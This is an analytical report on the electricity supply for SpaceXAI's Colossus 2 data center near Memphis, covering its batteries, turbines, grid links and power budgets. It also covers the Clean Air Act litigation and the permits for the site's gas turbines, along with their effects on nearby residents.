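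Batteries deal with most of this. They charge when the chips pause and discharge when the chips resume, so the load on the turbines stays nearly steady. Supplying 125 megawatts for two seconds takes only about 70 kilowatt-hours, roughly what an electric car's battery holds. The hard part is delivering it fast enough. A crashed run is more demanding, because the load vanishes and the turbines need time to wind down. If that took ten minutes, the batteries would have to absorb about 10 megawatt-hours. That is still a tiny fraction of the 5.9 gigawatt-hours that Knuhtsen and colleagues say SpaceXAI is installing, so the batteries must have other purposes besides smoothing.

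Large batteries at the edge of the site protect the turbines and the grid, but the swings still pass through the cables and transformers inside. Jensen and colleagues mention this problem but are more concerned with cost, because a company has to size a site-wide battery for the expected peak from the start. They propose putting a smaller battery at each rack instead, so the company can add batteries as it installs racks, and they have built a prototype. Nvidia's GB300 rack partly solves the problem with capacitors in its power supplies, which store a little electricity and release it almost instantly. The capacitors smooth out dips in demand that last up to about 60 milliseconds. During longer dips, the chips can do pointless arithmetic to keep demand up. When a job ends, Nvidia's "burner" lowers the draw slowly enough for the grid to handle.

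Meta also smooths its power draw by running calculations whose results it doesn't use. Its software can add up to 800 watts of artificial load per GPU, and on a training cluster that filled a whole site, it removed the power pulses completely while slowing training by less than 3%. But filling the dips brings the average draw closer to the peak and uses some of the electricity that the pauses would have saved. A battery returns most of the energy it stores, so SpaceXAI can steady its turbines without burning gas to run extra calculations.

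## Where would the electricity come from?

Colossus 2 has run almost entirely on gas turbines that SpaceXAI operates in Southaven. Those turbines can probably support the 550,000 chips that Musk counted in September. All 1.21 million chips would also need a large supply of power from TVA, and SpaceXAI was still working on the connection at the end of November.

| Source | Capacity | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
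| Temporary turbines | About 1.5 GW nameplate at the July 2026 peak (estimate) | Running, due to leave by July 2027 |
| Permanent turbines | 1.24 GW nameplate | None in place in mid-May 2026, plant still under construction in August |
| MLGW | Under 160 MW for Colossus 1 and the Tulane Road campus together | Running |
| Direct supply from TVA | Almost 1 GW, according to Musk | Approved in August 2026, no public date for switching on |
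| Megapacks | About 5.9 GWh of storage | Partly installed, generate nothing themselves |

### Why SpaceXAI generates its own power

Data centers usually buy electricity from the local utility, but xAI found that too slow. Utilities told Musk's team that powering the first cluster in Memphis would take years, according to *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by Cleanview, a firm that tracks power projects. xAI brought in gas generators on trailers instead and had Colossus 1 running about four months later. Cleanview says the wait for a grid connection is more than five years in markets such as Virginia.

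Even a modest grid supply took time. MLGW (2025) lists two requests from xAI for Colossus 1, of 150 megawatts each. LPM (2024), a Kentucky public broadcaster, reported that TVA's board approved the first in November 2024. The chips had been running for two months by then. xAI had to pay for a new substation and transmission line upgrades. In January 2025 the second request was still under initial review, and MLGW's chief executive, Doug McGowen, could not say when or whether that load would come online. Fortune (2025) reported that he also warned of limits to what Memphis's transmission lines could carry. xAI had just announced a goal of a million GPUs, but hadn't told the utility how much electricity they would need.

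The problem extends well beyond Memphis. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the country's power plants have almost no room for new load after covering peak demand and a safety reserve, and that this headroom will turn negative by 2027. Power companies add only about 15 gigawatts of dependable capacity a year, while new data centers alone need 21 gigawatts in 2026. Utilities also postpone power they have promised. In one typical case, a utility promises 500 megawatts for 2027, then moves the date to 2029 because it cannot get transformers and high-voltage breakers sooner.

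Waiting two years could cost SpaceX up to $30 billion in rent from Anthropic alone, which pays $1.25 billion a month for computing at the two Colossus sites. In April 2026 SpaceX agreed to buy mobile gas turbines and related equipment for about $2 billion, less than two months of that rent. Fuel and maintenance add to the expense but don't change the comparison much.

The industry calls this arrangement "behind the meter" because the electricity never passes through a utility's meter. Its main weakness is reliability. If one power plant on a regional grid fails, hundreds of others can make up for it, but a private plant has to keep spare turbines or batteries ready.

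### The temporary turbines

The turbines stand on the site of a former Duke Energy power plant in Southaven, and medium-voltage lines carry the electricity to the data center buildings. A gas turbine works much like a jet engine. It compresses air, burns gas in it, and uses the hot exhaust to spin a shaft that turns a generator. Many of the temporary turbines come on trailers, so SpaceXAI can add them far faster than it could build an ordinary power plant. Solaris Energy Infrastructure, which rents out turbines, has committed about 1,140 megawatts of them to the company.

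According to Cleanview, xAI started with 18 turbines in the summer of 2025 and had 27 late that year, with a combined capacity of 495 megawatts. It added 19 more, with about 500 megawatts, between March and May 2026. Mississippi's environmental regulator confirmed the resulting total of 46, but Cleanview counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May and estimated their capacity at 1.3 gigawatts. Regulators counted 69 by July, according to Scientific American.

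At the May average of 22 megawatts each, 69 turbines would have a nameplate capacity of about 1.5 gigawatts. This is a rough estimate because the models differ greatly in size.

Epoch AI calculated that the turbines could support about 900 megawatts of IT power in June, roughly 70% of the nameplate capacity that Cleanview had estimated a month earlier. Cooling and electrical losses account for some of the difference. Heat also reduces output, because hot air is thinner. Manufacturers rate gas turbines at 59 degrees Fahrenheit, and on a 95-degree afternoon a turbine can lose a tenth or more of its rated capacity. An operator that must avoid blackouts also keeps a few units in reserve.

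Cleanview says that the site has no connection to a large gas pipeline and relies on "a small domestic natural gas line". But gas turbines convert well under half of the energy in their fuel into electricity, so generating a gigawatt takes more than two gigawatts' worth of gas. That is far more than a neighborhood line could carry. Either the line is bigger than the description suggests or the turbines were running well below capacity in May. A larger gas supply could be as important to the expansion as more turbines.

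SpaceXAI says it is gradually retiring the temporary turbines and will remove the last of them by July 2027, iXBT reported in September.

### The permanent turbines

In March 2026, Mississippi approved 41 permanent turbines of three sizes for the same site, and it has since upheld the permit against a challenge.

| Model | Number | Capacity of each | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solar Titan 130 | 17 | 16.5 MW | 280 MW |
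| Solar Titan 350 | 16 | 35 MW | 560 MW |
| ProEnergy PE6000 | 8 | 50 MW | 400 MW |
| All | 41 | | 1,240 MW |

None of the 41 was in place in mid-May, according to Cleanview. In late August, Nashville Scene still described the plant as under construction. Some may have started since then, but there is no public evidence of how many.

An aerial photograph of a Titan 350 turbine at Southaven doesn't prove that the permanent plant has opened. Cleanview says the temporary and permanent turbines are separate sets of equipment, but both include the same models. Seven Titan 350s were already running there in September 2025, half a year before the state issued the permit.

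The permanent plant is also smaller than the temporary fleet at its peak. If SpaceXAI simply replaced the fleet with the plant, Colossus 2 would lose nearly 300 megawatts of nameplate capacity while its number of chips doubled.

Musk confirmed that SpaceX has also ordered five much larger turbines, of 380 megawatts each, from the South Korean manufacturer Doosan Enerbility. Together they would supply 1.9 gigawatts, more than all 41 permanent turbines. They would also need more backup, because losing one would remove as much power as losing seven or eight of the largest units in the permitted plant. Cleanview lists the order under Colossus 2 but has no delivery date for it, so neither of the budgets below includes it.

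### What MLGW supplies

Memphis's utility, MLGW, provides very little of the power for Colossus 2. It supplied less than 160 megawatts to the Tulane Road campus and Colossus 1 combined, according to an August report by the Memphis Commercial Appeal, which Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) summarizes.

Cleanview gives a much higher figure, 300 megawatts for Colossus 1 alone, which it inferred from satellite images that appear to show a finished second substation. But a substation shows how much power a site could receive, not how much the utility has agreed to deliver. The lower figure is better to use because it describes the actual supply.

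Colossus 1 also has just enough power for its own needs. Its 12 gas turbines total about 198 megawatts, and MLGW's supply brings that to a little under 360. The servers need about 320 megawatts at their rated draw, plus roughly a tenth more for cooling and losses.

The first 150 megawatts from MLGW go to Colossus 1, which leaves at most about 10 megawatts for Tulane Road, enough to run around 4,000 chips. This fits what McGowen said in August 2025, when Hardiman (2025) reported in *TVA likely to be backup power for xAI* that MLGW would provide at most a small amount of power to the company and that TVA might not provide much either.

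### The agreement with TVA

A year later, SpaceX's AI division, SpaceXAI, asked TVA to supply the Colossus 2 campus directly, Hardiman reported in *SpaceXAI asks for more power*. TVA normally sells electricity to local utilities such as MLGW, which resell it to homes and businesses. As a direct customer, SpaceXAI could bypass the local utility.

TVA's board approved the request on August 20, 2026. The customer is MZX Tech, a SpaceX subsidiary. TVA's Dan Pratt told the Commercial Appeal that SpaceXAI would build the transmission lines and transformers for the new load. The schedule therefore depends largely on SpaceXAI, which builds quickly but faces the same shortage of large transformers as other buyers.

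At the same meeting, the board created a separate rate for data centers above 5 megawatts, which SpaceXAI will pay. The rate is about 10% higher than what these data centers paid before. Smoky Mountain News' *TVA welcomes data centers, but at a price* (2026) reports that TVA is phasing it in over three years from October 1, 2026. TVA's finance chief, Tom Rice, said the rate reflects the cost of serving these customers. TVA (2026) says the rate is meant to keep households and manufacturers from subsidizing the growth of data centers.

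The size of the approved supply is less clear. TVA's announcement says only "Approved Load Greater than 100 megawatts", without naming the customer or giving an exact amount. Techstrong IT writes that SpaceXAI requested 100 megawatts for Macrohard and Minihard, while Voltgrid News treats 100 megawatts as a minimum. That figure is about a tenth of the supply Musk later described.

Both probably read too much into the number. West Kentucky Star's *TVA board meets in Murray; approves more power for Musk supercomputer* explained in 2024, when the board considered Colossus 1, that any use above 100 megawatts requires TVA's approval. "Greater than 100 megawatts" is most likely just the name of that category. The request had to exceed 100 megawatts to need a vote, but the agenda would have used the same words for a full gigawatt.

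### The 500-kilovolt link

On November 29, 2026, Musk wrote on X that SpaceX was connecting Colossus 2 to TVA "at half a megavolt", or 500 kilovolts, and that the link would provide almost a gigawatt of additional power. He gave no route or date for switching it on. Voltgrid News found no statement from TVA or MLGW that afternoon, but TVA has since posted about the link.

The voltage is consistent with a supply of that size. The power a line carries is its voltage multiplied by its current, and the current wastes energy by heating the wires. At ten times the voltage, a line carries the same power with a tenth of the current and loses a hundredth as much energy in the same wires. Nobody would build a 500-kilovolt connection for 100 megawatts, so the plan to use one suggests that SpaceXAI expects far more than the minimum in TVA's announcement.

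Cleanview reports that by May 2025, MLGW was already studying options to supply Colossus 2 with between 260 megawatts and 1.1 gigawatts. Musk's figure is near the top of that range.

TVA might not be able to spare the power at all times. It says it is building 4,120 megawatts of new generating capacity and considering 3,000 more. A gigawatt for one customer would use about a quarter of the capacity under construction, and TVA expects the region to need 11 to 32 gigawatts of additional capacity by 2040.

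Jeff Lyash, TVA's chief executive in 2024, told LPM that TVA has an obligation to serve and its answer "will always be yes", but that it can set conditions. For the first 150 megawatts at Colossus 1, xAI had to develop a program for cutting its use when grid demand peaks. TVA has not disclosed the terms of the new agreement. If they include a similar condition, Colossus 2 could lose part of its grid supply on the hottest afternoons, when its own turbines also produce the least.

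### What the batteries can do

SpaceXAI has been installing an unusually large number of Tesla Megapack batteries at Colossus 2. Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center* reports that a satellite image from July 2026 shows 720 of them. In September SpaceXAI said that it planned 3.3 gigawatt-hours of capacity and that this could power all of Memphis for two hours. By early November Knuhtsen and colleagues had counted 1,377 Megapacks, with a total capacity of about 5.9 gigawatt-hours, and they expected more.

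These figures are reasonably consistent. The November count works out to 4.3 megawatt-hours per Megapack. At that rate, the 720 Megapacks in July would hold 3.1 gigawatt-hours, close to the company's figure. The company's comparison implies that Memphis uses about 1.65 gigawatts, so Colossus 2 would use 1.6 to 1.9 times as much with all 1.21 million chips.

A gigawatt-hour is the energy a one-gigawatt supply delivers in an hour, so dividing the stored energy by the load gives the time until the batteries are empty.

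| What the batteries would have to replace | Load | Time from 5.9 GWh |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All power for 1.21 million chips | 2.7 to 3.2 GW | About 2 hours |
| All power for 550,000 chips | 1.2 to 1.4 GW | 4 to 5 hours |
| The whole TVA link | 1 GW | Almost 6 hours |
| A shortfall of 300 MW | 0.3 GW | About 20 hours |
| One 50 MW turbine | 0.05 GW | About 5 days |

These are upper limits because they assume full batteries and no losses. The first row may also be unachievable because a battery can deliver only a limited amount of power at once. Cleanview's figures for Colossus 1 work out to 1.9 megawatts per Megapack in 2025 and 1.0 in 2026. At those rates, 1,377 Megapacks could deliver between 1.4 and 2.7 gigawatts. At the lower rate, they could power only about half of the finished site.

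Using the batteries to replace the TVA link for a few hours is much more realistic and may be the main reason for buying so many. They would let xAI leave the grid during an afternoon peak, as TVA asked it to do in 2024, without switching off any chips. They would also give xAI time to start a spare turbine after a breakdown.

Batteries cannot make up for a permanent shortage. If the turbines and the grid always supply less power than the chips use, the batteries will run down and there will be no spare power to recharge them.

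### SemiAnalysis's estimate for the second half of 2027

The last temporary turbines are due to leave in July 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues, writing for SemiAnalysis, assume that TVA will supply about 1.2 gigawatts after that. Another 1.3 gigawatts of computing would depend on the permanent turbines, which have a nameplate capacity of 1.24 gigawatts. That would leave a gap of 60 megawatts if the turbines ran at full capacity, but SemiAnalysis thinks the actual shortfall could exceed 300 megawatts.

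Suppose that on a summer afternoon, heat reduces the output of every turbine by 15% and two of the 50-megawatt units are down for repairs. The plant would then deliver about 970 megawatts, 330 short of the 1.3 gigawatts needed. If the 1.3 gigawatts covers only the computing equipment, cooling adds at least another 130 megawatts and the shortfall grows to around 460.

The TVA figure matters just as much. Musk described the link as "almost a gigawatt" nearly four weeks after SemiAnalysis published its article, which had assumed about 200 megawatts more. With the smaller supply, the gap that afternoon would be more than 500 megawatts.

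Knuhtsen and colleagues say SpaceX's plan includes the giant battery and the relocation of mobile turbines. The batteries would work well for a shortfall of a few hours. Covering 300 megawatts for six hours takes 1.8 gigawatt-hours, less than a third of what the batteries hold, and recharging them over the next twelve hours would take about 150 megawatts of spare power. That much spare power is plausible on a cool night, but recharging would be harder during a long heat wave. If the shortfall were 500 megawatts around the clock, the batteries would be empty in half a day.

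Moving the turbines would help Colossus 2 only if they could still supply it with electricity from their new location. SpaceX has other sites that need power, and a turbine moved to Texas would not supply electricity to Southaven.

The company could also reduce demand by limiting the chips' power. This could save about 220 megawatts across the finished site, enough to cover most of a 300-megawatt shortage without new equipment. A shortage of that size would therefore probably slow Colossus 2 a little rather than shut down part of it.

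### A budget for January 2027

January is easier to plan for because the temporary turbines can still be on site and cold air lets them run at their full rating. If Musk's schedule holds, all three batches of chips will have arrived by then. The site's demand will depend on how many batches have actually arrived.

| Chips running | Facility power needed |
| --- | --- |
| 550,000 (September count) | 1.2 to 1.4 GW |
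| 770,000 (one batch added) | 1.7 to 2.0 GW |
| 990,000 (two batches added) | 2.2 to 2.6 GW |
| 1,210,000 (all three added) | 2.7 to 3.2 GW |

The supply estimate assumes that all 69 temporary turbines are still in place, that regulators let them run alongside the permanent ones, that a tenth of the gas capacity is always down or in reserve, and that the TVA link, if it is ready, delivers a full gigawatt. It leaves out MLGW's few megawatts, which are too small to matter.

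| Turbines available | Supply without the TVA link | Supply with the TVA link |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Temporary only | 1.4 GW | 2.4 GW |
| Temporary and half of the permanent capacity | 1.9 GW | 2.9 GW |
| Temporary and all of the permanent capacity | 2.5 GW | 3.5 GW |

Without the link, the temporary turbines can supply just enough power for the September chips. The first batch needs a good part of the permanent plant, and the second needs nearly all of it. Even the full plant can't supply enough power for the third, although the shortfall is small at the low end of the demand range. SpaceXAI might be able to run the third batch by limiting the chips' power or keeping almost no spare turbines.

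The outlook for electricity supply is much better with the link. The temporary turbines and TVA could power two batches even if none of the permanent plant were ready. Half of the permanent plant would be enough for all three under most assumptions.

Epoch AI's August forecast is closer to the scenario without the link. Epoch AI projected enough power for about 1.5 gigawatts of computing equipment in early 2027. At its own rates of power use per chip, that would run roughly 680,000 chips, a little more than half of Musk's total. That forecast predates Musk's post about TVA, so it is probably too low if SpaceXAI finishes the link on time.

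The January power budget would be harder to meet during a cold snap. Electric heating drives up demand across the Tennessee Valley on freezing mornings, and TVA might then ask SpaceXAI to cut its use. The batteries could replace the full gigawatt for almost six hours, which would probably get the site through one such morning, but they would have to recharge before the next.

Every version of this budget needs the temporary turbines. If they were gone by January, the complete permanent plant and the TVA link would together supply about 2.1 gigawatts, enough for between 800,000 and 970,000 chips.

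## Are the gas turbines legal, and how do they affect people nearby?

A federal judge ruled on October 30, 2026, that the temporary turbines at Southaven are not exempt from air permits. The company had relied on that exemption since August 2025. The judge has not decided whether the company broke the law or has to switch any turbines off. The 41 permanent turbines have a permit, which Mississippi upheld in November. Neighbors complain about both noise and pollution. Most of the published pollution figures are estimates of what the turbines could emit, not measurements of the air.

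### When a turbine on a trailer needs a permit

The Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, treats a power plant differently from a truck. A power plant is a stationary source, and if it could emit large amounts of pollution, its owner needs a permit before building it. The permit process takes months, includes a chance for the public to comment, and requires the owner of a large plant to use the best available pollution controls. A truck is a mobile source, so its engine has to meet emission standards, but the driver doesn't need a permit for each place it parks.

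On July 29, 2025, the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) told xAI in a letter that it would treat each turbine as a mobile source rather than a stationary one if it stayed on its trailer and left within twelve months. So xAI could start generating power immediately while it planned a permanent plant on the same land, according to The Daily Memphian's *Plans for Southaven xAI site could mean more air emissions for Memphis* (2025). The permit for the permanent plant later took about seven months.

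Opponents argue that the turbines are legally stationary even though they are on wheels. Federal law defines a stationary turbine as one that is "not self-propelled or intended to be propelled while performing its function", according to DeSoto County News. A turbine on a parked trailer fits that definition because it stays parked while it generates electricity. The opponents also argue that Mississippi had no power to grant the exemption, because a state regulator cannot excuse a polluter from permits that the federal act requires, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center*.

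The position of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is less clear. It published a rule on stationary combustion turbines on January 15, 2026. Floodlight, an environmental news outlet, treats the rule as a directive that applied to the Southaven turbines in its investigation *'A different set of rules'*. Floodlight flew a drone with a thermal camera over the site in late January and found 15 turbines running without permits. Bruce Buckheit, a former EPA enforcement official, told Floodlight that one might have expected at least a stop-work order by then.

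None came. In June the Justice Department asked a court to dismiss the case against xAI. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*, the dispute partly concerns the EPA's alleged decision not to require a permit review. This conflicts with the January rule less than it might seem. The Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, cites the rule by its official title, a review of "performance standards", which are emission limits for new equipment. Permits are a separate program. An agency can also think a company needs a permit and still choose not to take action against the company.

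### The NAACP's lawsuit

The Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue a polluter when the government doesn't. The NAACP's *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act*, dated February 13, 2026, announced that the civil rights organization would do so. The NAACP waited 60 days and sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech on April 14. Two nonprofit law groups, Earthjustice and the Southern Environmental Law Center, represent the NAACP.

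The complaint concerned 27 turbines, but 37 were on site the day it was filed, according to a July state inventory that lists each turbine's arrival date. There were 54 on May 6, when the NAACP asked in its *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) for a court order to stop the turbines before a trial. In all, the company added 32 turbines after the NAACP sued.

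xAI asked the court in June to dismiss the case. It argued that the turbines were exempt, that the NAACP had no right to sue on behalf of its members, and that states have "primary responsibility" for air quality. It also attacked citizen suits in general, on the ground that only the executive branch can enforce federal law. The Supreme Court had declined to hear two cases with that argument the year before, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026).

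The federal government took xAI's side. In *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal*, the Justice Department asked to join the case as a plaintiff and then have it permanently dismissed. It argued that enforcement belongs to the executive branch, so the government may end a private enforcement case it objects to, according to the law firm Mitchell Williams' *Clean Air Act*. Latitude Media's *Can Musk and DOJ win a shortcut for behind-the-meter data center power* reports that the military uses a version of Grok for a range of activities, and that the Justice Department also said a delay in developing the models would threaten national security.

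Judge Debra M. Brown rejected both attempts within two weeks. On October 19 she let the government join the case but not end it, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). On October 30 she refused xAI's own request to dismiss the case. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brown accepted that MDEQ had told xAI about its view of the turbines, but held that the court did not have to agree with that view.

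Under the Clean Air Act, each state writes a plan for meeting federal air standards, and federal courts can enforce the plan once the EPA approves it. Mississippi's plan adopts federal definitions, and Brown wrote that the plant is not a mobile source under those definitions. She also held that the NAACP had the right to sue and that citizen suits are constitutional, because people who sue in their own name over harm to themselves "are not exercising the federal government's executive power".

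When judges refuse to dismiss a case, they often decide only that the claims would be valid if the facts were as the plaintiffs describe. This judge also rejected xAI's main defense on a point of law, so the company will have a hard time defending the missing permits. But her ruling doesn't impose a penalty, order a shutdown or establish that xAI violated the act. xAI can still argue that it relied in good faith on the state's letter, which might matter more to the size of a penalty than to whether it violated the act.

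The NAACP wants civil penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If a court counted the whole plant as one violation, the maximum penalty for a year would be about $45 million. If it counted each of the first 27 turbines separately, the maximum would be about $1.2 billion, roughly what Anthropic pays SpaceX for a month of computing. Judges rarely have to impose the maximum, so an order to stop running the turbines threatens a company with this income much more than a fine does.

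An appeal could delay the case. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) reports that xAI has asked the regional federal appeals court to pause the case, and told the court that the military relies on Grok for targeting. Bot Mutiny is a small site and doesn't report whether the court granted the request, so this is weaker evidence than the rulings.

### The agreement to remove the temporary turbines

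While the suit was under way, the company reached a separate agreement with the state. In the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026), dated July 30, MZX Tech promised to bring in no more temporary turbines and to retire all 69 by fixed dates, the last on July 14, 2027. It must also report every two weeks which ones it has shut down. In return, the state agreed that running the turbines without permits had not violated Mississippi's rules.

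The inventory attached to the order puts the fleet's nameplate capacity at about 1.78 gigawatts. This is higher than the 1.5 gigawatts estimated from Cleanview's average turbine size because most of the later turbines were larger than the early ones. The table shows the total capacity of the turbines that may still run on each date.

| Date | Temporary turbines left | Nameplate capacity |
| --- | --- | --- |
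| July 15, 2026 | 69 | 1.78 GW |
| End of August 2026 | 58 | 1.49 GW |
| January 1, 2027 | 42 | 1.20 GW |
| End of March 2027 | 35 | 0.99 GW |
| End of April 2027 | 24 | 0.70 GW |
| End of May 2027 | 11 | 0.32 GW |
| July 15, 2027 | 0 | 0 |

The company met the first deadlines for removing turbines. The Daily Memphian's *SpaceXAI removes 11 controversial turbines from Southaven* reported on August 31 that 11 were gone, the number due by then. The company doesn't have to remove any more until December 17, so 58 may still be there in early December.

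Most of the turbines leave within twelve months of arriving, as the 2025 letter required, but the state let thirteen run until December 31, 2026 because supply problems had delayed some of the permanent turbines. Three of the thirteen arrived on August 1, 2025, so they can stay for 17 months. MDEQ justified this by saying that the thirteen are the cleanest machines in the fleet and can meet the limits in the permanent plant's permit. That is a sensible reason to keep these turbines rather than others, but it has no bearing on whether they are mobile or temporary. Our Tupelo's *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* notes that the state had originally made the exemption "contingent" on those two conditions.

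Environmental groups objected to the whole arrangement, saying it would let illegal pollution continue for another year, according to Memphis Flyer's *Environmental groups call out SpaceXAI and MDEQ over agreed order*. The company presented the arrangement as a step toward permanent, permitted power.

Under the agreement, the state still treats the turbines as mobile sources until they retire, but the federal court's October ruling held that they never were. MDEQ can promise not to punish the company, but the NAACP didn't sign the agreement and can continue its suit. The company can cite the retirement dates to tell the judge that the problem is going away, and the NAACP can respond that most of the capacity will run through the winter.

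### The permit for the permanent turbines

Mississippi's Permit Board approved the 41 permanent turbines on March 10, 2026. Opponents objected to both the decision and the process. The board met on an election day, nearly three hours from the communities around the plant, and the NAACP (2026) said that regulators had ignored residents' comments and broken the agency's own policies. Regulators replied that they had followed the public comment process and that the plant met state and federal standards, according to the news aggregator Particle News (*Mississippi regulators approve xAI's 41-turbine gas plant for Southaven data hubs*).

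The Southern Environmental Law Center (2026) announced a challenge on April 9, arguing that the plant would be one of the largest sources of smog-forming pollution in an area that already fails the federal smog standard. Shannon Samsa of the Safe and Sound Coalition, a residents' group, said officials had every opportunity to slow down and evaluate the risks but pushed the project forward.

The challenge took seven months to reach a hearing, and construction continued meanwhile. Ireland (2026) reported in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* that the board heard evidence on November 9 and 10 and upheld the permit. The Daily Memphian's *Mississippi regulator affirms SpaceXAI turbine permits* described the outcome as the regulator ruling in its own favor. That is fair, because the board was reviewing its own decision, and a court would be more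 independent. But the permit is valid for now, and the NAACP's suit over the temporary turbines doesn't affect it.

In November, state regulators said SpaceXAI could face $6.1 million in fines for alleged water permit violations at its Southaven sites (*SpaceXAI could face $6.1M in Southaven water permit fines*, 2026), about as much as Anthropic pays SpaceX every three and a half hours.

### How much pollution the turbines produce

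Burning gas at high temperature makes nitrogen and oxygen in the air combine into nitrogen oxides. These irritate the lungs, and in sunlight they help form ozone, the main ingredient of smog. Turbines also release fine particles, small enough to travel deep into the lungs, and formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* puts the plant half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school, and gives these figures for the first 27 turbines:

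| Pollutant | Potential emissions of 27 turbines, tons a year |
| --- | --- |
| Nitrogen oxides | More than 1,700 |
| Carbon monoxide | Up to 500 |
| Fine particles | Up to 180 |
| Formaldehyde | Up to 19 |

The NAACP's lawyers say this probably makes the plant the largest industrial source of nitrogen oxides in greater Memphis. After the October ruling, Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reported much higher alleged totals of over 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde a year. The two sets of figures are consistent if the later one covers all 69 turbines. The fleet's capacity roughly tripled between January and July, and the later nitrogen oxides figure is also roughly triple the earlier one.

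These are the plaintiffs' figures for potential emissions, which usually means what a plant would release if it ran at full output all year. Permit law uses that measure because a regulator has to decide before the plant opens. Actual emissions are lower. Floodlight saw 15 of the 27 turbines running in late January, which would put nitrogen oxides at very roughly 950 tons a year if that day was typical and the turbines were all alike. By September the site had 550,000 chips, enough to need most of the remaining turbines, so actual emissions were probably closer to the potential figures in the autumn than in the previous winter.

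A turbine's emissions depend heavily on its pollution controls, and most of the temporary turbines have only a basic one. In 55 of the 69, purified water cools the flame so that less nitrogen oxide forms. The other 14 have a catalyst in the exhaust that turns most of the nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water, and a second catalyst that breaks down carbon monoxide and some organic compounds. These 14 make up only 13% of the fleet's capacity. The July agreement requires emissions tests only for them, although the other 55 are likely dirtier. Until the tests, the claim that the 14 meet the permanent plant's limits rested on the manufacturer's specifications.

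The state says the permanent plant's permit sets the strictest limits that apply to turbines at a large stationary source, so replacing the temporary turbines should reduce pollution per unit of electricity. The benefit to neighbors is less clear, because the temporary turbines are due to leave within a year, while the permanent plant may run for decades.

How much pollution people breathe depends on the wind, the weather, the height of the exhaust stacks and the distance from them, so it can't be determined from tons emitted per year alone. Particle News mentions a University of Tennessee study that linked earlier turbine use to more air pollution in greater Memphis. It also mentions an MDEQ official's assurance that no nearby resident would face unhealthy levels from the permanent plant. Both could be right, because pollution can rise and still stay below a legal limit. The study covered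 earlier turbines, so it provides little evidence about a plant that reached its full size only in July 2026, and the official was making a prediction.

Neither one is evidence that the turbines have made anyone ill. The NAACP's case is based on a higher risk of asthma attacks and heart disease, which is reasonable given the general effects of these pollutants. Showing an effect in Southaven would require monitors upwind and downwind of the plant, and health records from before and after it opened. Even then, it could be hard to separate the plant's effect from that of the many trucks and factories in the metropolitan area.

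### Noise, home buyouts and the local economy

Residents complain of a constant hum from the plant, and in June 2026 a group of them filed a class action over noise and vibration, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing*. Their suit is separate from the NAACP's and doesn't depend on air permits. NAACP members also describe losing sleep, spending less time in their gardens and having family over less often, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down*.

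In September the company began offering to buy the homes of residents who agreed not to join a suit against it, according to a letter to residents reported in *xAI Looks to Buy Out Southaven Residents Who Agree Not to Sue* (Ireland, 2026). For a family that wants to leave, a sale could be worth more than years of litigation with an uncertain result. But each sale removes a potential plaintiff and witness, and it doesn't help residents who want to stay and have less noise. The offer doesn't prove that the noise is unlawful, since companies often pay to avoid a trial they might win.

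The case for the project is mostly economic. Mississippi's governor has promoted it as an investment of more than $20 billion, a figure SuperTalk Mississippi's *SpaceXAI removing temporary turbines from Southaven data center* (2026) repeated in July. The company emphasizes that its permanent 1.2-gigawatt plant will operate under a Clean Air Act permit, as Memphis Flyer reported, and that it put extra controls on the temporary turbines at the state's request.

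Much of the $20 billion would not become local income, though. At Merritt's price of $15 billion for 220,000 chips, the chips for one Southaven building would cost three-quarters of that amount, and the money would go to Nvidia and its suppliers. Construction employs many people only briefly, and a finished data center needs few workers for its size. Property and sales taxes could be worth more to the area than wages, depending on how much of the equipment the state and county exempt.

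Southaven and Mississippi collect any taxes from the buildings and power plant in Southaven. Memphis residents breathe the same air, but their city doesn't receive those taxes, and they have no vote over Mississippi's regulators.

### What a court order would do to the chips

In August xAI told the court that an abrupt loss of power from the Southaven plant would cause "catastrophic harms". It said Grok would "largely cease to function" and hundreds of millions of users would notice, according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sounds Alarm Over Power Shutdown* (2026). The claim is plausible, although xAI is fighting an injunction and so has a reason to describe the worst case. The site has almost no other power, and SpaceXAI has rented out Colossus 1, so it cannot easily move Grok back there. The batteries would last four or five hours, enough to save work and shut down in an orderly way, but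 not to keep operating.

The number of chips that could run after a shutdown depends on which other power sources are ready. These estimates again assume that a tenth of the permanent plant's capacity is kept in reserve and that the TVA link supplies a full gigawatt.

| Power available without the temporary turbines | Supply | Chips it could run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither the permanent plant nor the TVA link | Almost none | A few thousand |
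| Half of the permanent plant | 0.6 GW | 210,000 to 260,000 |
| The TVA link alone | 1.0 GW | 380,000 to 460,000 |
| All of the permanent plant | 1.1 GW | 420,000 to 510,000 |
| The TVA link and half of the permanent plant | 1.6 GW | 590,000 to 710,000 |
| The TVA link and all of the permanent plant | 2.1 GW | 800,000 to 970,000 |

No row reaches 1.21 million, and most fall short even of September's 550,000.

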